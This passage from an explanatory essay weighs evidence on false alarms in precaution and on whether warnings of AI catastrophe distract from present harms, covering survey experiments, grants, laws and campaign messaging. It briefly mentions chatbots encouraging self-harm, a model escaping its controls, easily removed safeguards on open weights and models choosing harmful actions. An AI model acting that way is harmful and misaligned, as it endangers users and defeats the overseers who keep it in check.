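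Cox (2007) adds in *Regulatory False Positives* that the researchers called some risks real without evidence of actual or potential harm. For example, they sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The list also counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although American regulators consider it generally safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that others might sort the cases somewhat differently, but stand by their main finding.

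Counting an alarm as false only if regulators acted on it leaves out some harmful alarms. In 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, based on 12 children. Large studies found no link, but by then many British parents had refused the vaccine. Because health agencies kept recommending it, the case counts as an "unregulated alarm". In a critique on Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, wrongly says that the list treats the MMR question as unsettled, but it is right that the scare put children in danger.

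The search also covered only health and the environment. The 88 do not include the fear of overpopulation or the year-2000 problem, which edie reports had been a candidate for later study. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The famines he expected did not come, largely because farmers adopted much more productive crops. But similar fears helped to justify a campaign in which India's government sterilised millions of people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under pressure or by force.

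Even if all 88 cases were classified correctly, they could not show how often precaution is mistaken, because the list includes only measures that someone had already criticized. Estimating that rate would require a random sample of precautionary measures. Hansen and Tickner's evidence therefore does not support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed ones.

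### What the record leaves out

Lists of ignored warnings have a similar fault. Suppose people dismiss 1,000 warnings and 20 of them prove right. Historians will write about the 20 that ended in disaster, and hardly anyone will remember the other 980. A reader of the histories could conclude that ignored warnings are always right, when only 2% of these were. So asbestos, lead and Fukushima show that dismissing a warning can do great harm, but not how likely the next warning is to be true.

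People can partly correct for this by starting with the warnings and then finding out what happened, as a medical trial follows every patient from the beginning. This would be hard for technology because someone would have to decide which warnings were serious enough to include. Even if only 2% of the warnings proved correct, that could be enough to justify a cheap precaution, such as putting a generator on higher ground.

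In almost all these cases people also had a chance to recover. They banned asbestos and leaded petrol after the harm became clear, and Japan rewrote its nuclear safety rules after 2011. They could also reverse excessive precautions. The swine flu programme ended within months, and Japan began restarting reactors in 2015. This experience supports waiting for evidence and correcting mistakes when the damage is limited, but it offers much less support for waiting when the first full-scale disaster would leave no chance to recover.

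The historical record cannot contain a case of human extinction, because nobody would survive to record it. People who look back will always find that humanity has survived every danger so far, whether through care or luck. The record is still informative about old natural hazards. Homo sapiens has existed for around 200,000 years, which would be very surprising if asteroids and volcanoes had a 1% chance of killing everyone each century. Humanity has no comparable record of surviving alongside powerful AI.

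## Whether concern about future catastrophe distracts from present harm

Many researchers who study AI's effects on society accept the distraction argument, that warnings of future AI catastrophe do harm by drawing attention away from the harm AI does now. A warning can do harm just by changing what people worry about. The MMR scare, for example, put children in danger even though regulators never acted on it.

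### The present harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and three colleagues objected in a statement (DAIR, 2023) that the call ignored harm already under way. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to make their products. They also said synthetic text and images were spreading prejudice and making information less reliable, and that power was becoming concentrated among a few people. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for whatever their systems produced.

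Melanie Mitchell, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, told the newspaper *El País* in April 2024 that focusing on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". She had just mentioned disinformation, deepfakes and biased facial recognition. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* also lists environmental damage among present harms, and gives an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling.

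The AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* excerpts a June 2023 editorial from *Nature*. The editorial objected that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate while others are left out.

Lazar, Howard and Arvind Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They wrote that most people who had signed that year's extinction statement seemed to think runaway AI was some way off, while existing AI was already doing harm that people could reduce without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

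Lazar and colleagues' point about urgency was fair in May 2023, but it depended on the forecasts of the time. Amodei, who signed the statement, now fears that a swarm of AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within a year. Someone who shares his forecast can accept their whole argument about urgency and still rank catastrophe among the top priorities.

*Nature and the machines* criticises the editorial for failing to consider the consequences of being wrong. If an influential journal persuades scientists to stop discussing a danger that turns out to be real, it has helped to prevent a warning that was needed. This is a good objection to telling people to stop talking about the risk, but a weaker one to asking them to talk about it less, since false alarms also do harm.

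### The premises

Swoboda and colleagues set the distraction argument out like this:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves. It lets AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks. It leads politicians to aim their laws at future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI does today.
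3. Therefore it distracts from that harm.

Both premises are factual claims, so evidence could support or refute them even if no one knows how likely a catastrophe is. But to conclude that people should talk less about extinction, the critics need another premise, that present harms deserve the attention more. A doctor who treats a patient's chest pain before a sprained ankle is not distracted, unless the chest pain is minor. People who disagree about the size of the risk will therefore disagree about what counts as a distraction, even if they accept both premises.

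Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. They doubt that the warnings caused the investment boom. Executives have a lot of influence over AI policy, but so do executives in most industries, and those in tobacco and energy gained it while playing down dangers. AI companies also talk about present harms. In February 2024, Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the image feature offline.

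One of Swoboda's six co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a pause. Some of the paper's evidence is also thin. Google's response to one embarrassing product shows that a company will deal with a present harm when customers notice it, but gives little reason to expect the same for harms to people with less influence, such as the workers who filter violent material out of training data.

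### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument on ordinary people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi asked ChatGPT to rewrite real news headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about present harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a fourth read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how large their impact would be, though in June they rated all three.

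The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of *present* harms. A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upwards because they were testing dozens of hypotheses, and a few would have looked true by chance.

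| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
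| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results suggests distraction. In the May experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly misses significance at the usual 0.05 level. The June experiment did not reproduce the fall. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points. The average across the two experiments is a fall of about 0.15 points, so if the headlines distracted people, they did so only slightly. In June, participants also rated present harms as clearly more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

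The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and that worrying about extinction uses it up. Hoes told the University of Zurich, where she and Gilardi work, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further by treating the experiments as proof that long-term concerns don't distract from present harms, which the experiments can't show.

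The participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately. By 2024 most of them had probably heard that AI might end the world, so the experiments measured the effect of one more reminder, not of several years of warnings. People can also rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten without giving anything up, whereas a minister with one free afternoon has to choose which meeting to attend. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the results do not settle how institutions set agendas and divide money, expertise and regulators' attention.

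### How institutions divide their attention

Häggström (2024) describes two ways that concern about catastrophe could affect attention to present harms in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. If institutions have a fixed amount of attention for AI, giving more of it to catastrophe leaves less for everything else. But alarm about catastrophe could also make AI as a whole seem more important, and some of the extra attention could go to present harms.

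Suppose a newspaper prints 100 stories a year about the dangers of AI, 20 on extinction and 80 on present harms, and then doubles its coverage of extinction to 40 stories. If the total stays at 100, stories on present harms fall to 60. If interest in AI grows and the total reaches 130, they rise to 90. Coverage of present harms shrinks only if the total grows by fewer than 20 stories. The extra stories may still displace coverage of other subjects. Richards and colleagues worry that a focus on extinction by AI could take attention from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

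Grants to groups that work on present harms give some idea of whether concern about future catastrophe draws support away from them. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the first big wave of extinction warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's yearly support for DAIR rose by about two-thirds. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work of this kind.

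These figures make a collapse in funding very unlikely. But ChatGPT had drawn more attention to everything about AI, so the grants might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. The two kinds of work also seem to rely largely on different donors and so compete for little of the same money.

Politicians have also acted on both present harms and catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. In autumn 2025 he signed a law on catastrophic risks from the largest models and, two weeks later, one on companion chatbots. Donald Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 was a setback for both causes. Nobody can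 know which laws politicians would have written if they had never heard of extinction risk, but they do not appear to have neglected present harms because of it.

The critics have a better case where places are limited, because an invitation given to one expert cannot go to another. Britain held a summit on AI safety in November 2023, and three of its four sessions on risk were about catastrophic dangers or closely related ones. The fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers explained that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms. That was a reasonable division of labour, but the summit was the event that heads of government attended and television covered. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, complained in the *Nature* editorial that letters from technology leaders were "drawing boundaries around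 who counts as an expert".

Britain later provided a clearer example. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its job. The institute would no longer work on bias, a present harm, but would still work on chemical weapons, biological weapons and cyberattacks. Fear of extinction was probably not the main reason for the change, because the government was also trying to promote AI and stay close to Washington.

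*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a British House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. The article argues that neither side of this debate pays enough attention to poorer countries, and that disinformation will probably do more damage there.

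Evidence about newsrooms is weaker. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines that found alarming coverage of AI often raised existential themes. This suggests that such warnings sell newspapers, but counting published headlines does not show which stories editors left out.

Häggström also looked for people on the safety side who want critics of bias or deepfakes to keep quiet, and found few. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, considers replacement by AI a more serious threat than discrimination, but says discrimination needs urgent attention. Häggström admits that he sympathizes with the safety side. Safety advocates also have less reason to complain about attention, since their cause has just attracted presidents and prime ministers, so their restraint is weak evidence that no other cause is losing attention.

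### What moves the public

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe now think it is a poor subject for a campaign. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

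Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came next, with modest scores. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The method forces people to choose, which makes it more like politics than the ratings in the Zurich experiments were. But it shows only that one message beat another, so messages about extinction could still persuade many people. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist, lowered the score for mental health. And choosing a message in a survey is much easier than going to a meeting. In focus groups, people worried about their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, because they thought it was up to them to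 retrain.

The people who ran the test had a stake in the result. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to interest the public in AI risk. They want stronger rules against catastrophic risk, so they had no obvious reason to hope that their main worry doesn't interest people. But Seismic had already published research recommending campaigns about jobs and relationships, and the test supported that advice.

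Internet searches show the same pattern. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, hardly anyone searched for "AI regulation" after the extinction statement of 2023 or the British summit. Searches rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported that Adam Raine, a teenager, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

If extinction warnings interest the public so little, they can hardly be drawing much of its attention away from other issues. This weakens the distraction argument as applied to voters, but not as applied to ministers and officials, who hear the warnings from people they know. The evidence of low public interest may also be out of date. Jacob Coxon's posts about extinction drew more than 150 million views within two days in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face had given people something concrete to picture. However, views don't measure how people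 would vote, and nobody seems to have repeated the message test since.

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to start with harms that people already feel, then ask for rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They compare this with the environmental movement, which united separate worries about air, wildlife and energy. They warn that politicians might stop at a shallow measure, such as an age limit for chatbots, which could help children but would do nothing about an engineered disease.

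The advice is sensible if the present harm alone would justify the rules. If it wouldn't, campaigners are asking parents to support the rules for an undisclosed reason, and parents who find out may trust the next warning less. Messages about weapons scored only modestly but still did better than messages about extinction. This suggests that people who worry mainly about misuse can instead talk openly about a catastrophe without mentioning extinction.

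### Shared and competing remedies

The advice depends on the two concerns sharing remedies. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, report the view that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. One reason, given in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), is that today's AI can make older dangers worse. For instance, a government confused by false information may handle a nuclear crisis badly. Lazar and colleagues add that a society that won't do the hard work of controlling present AI has little reason to trust itself with what comes later. But such a general connection does not show that any particular measure serves both purposes.

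Independent testing before release largely addresses both present and future harms. A company may not want outsiders to find out that its chatbot encourages suicidal teenagers to harm themselves, or that it helps amateurs make a virus. In both cases, a law has to give testers access to the model and let someone delay the release if the testers find a serious fault. The first test needs psychologists and the second needs biologists, and a regulator with ten testers would still have to divide their time. But once testers have access, adding a second kind of test costs much less than starting from nothing.

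Whistleblower protection is an even better example, because it needs hardly any staff or money. The same law can protect an employee who knows that managers hid evidence of harm to children and one who knows that a model has escaped its controls, so the two don't have to agree on which danger matters more.

Legal liability, which Trippenbach and colleagues also list, works better for present harms than for catastrophes. A family can sue a company over a death, but after an extinction there would be no court to hear the case. Even in a survivable catastrophe, a company worth $100 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it far too little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

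Swoboda and colleagues accept that the two concerns sometimes compete. For example, cleaning prejudice and abuse out of training data may help with bias but do nothing about existential risk. This conflict is mild because the two aims compete only for money. It may be milder than they thought, since Tice and colleagues later found that changing the text about AI in a model's training data could make the model choose harmful actions less often. The same people and tools could probably work on both problems.

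The conflict over who may have powerful models is much sharper. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can run the model, look for bias in it and build on it without a large company's permission. That helps reduce the concentration of power that worries Gebru. But anyone can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it, which is dangerous if the model can help someone make a biological weapon. A law that kept such models closed would reduce the chance of catastrophe and leave a few companies in control of them. Lazar and colleagues had this kind of result in mind when they objected that the industry's proposals against rogue AI would strengthen the industry.

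A government could reduce the conflict by closing only the models that fail a test for dangerous abilities, and by giving independent researchers supervised access to those. It would still have to decide how dangerous a model must be before it is closed, and people who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% will want more models open than people who put it at 10%.
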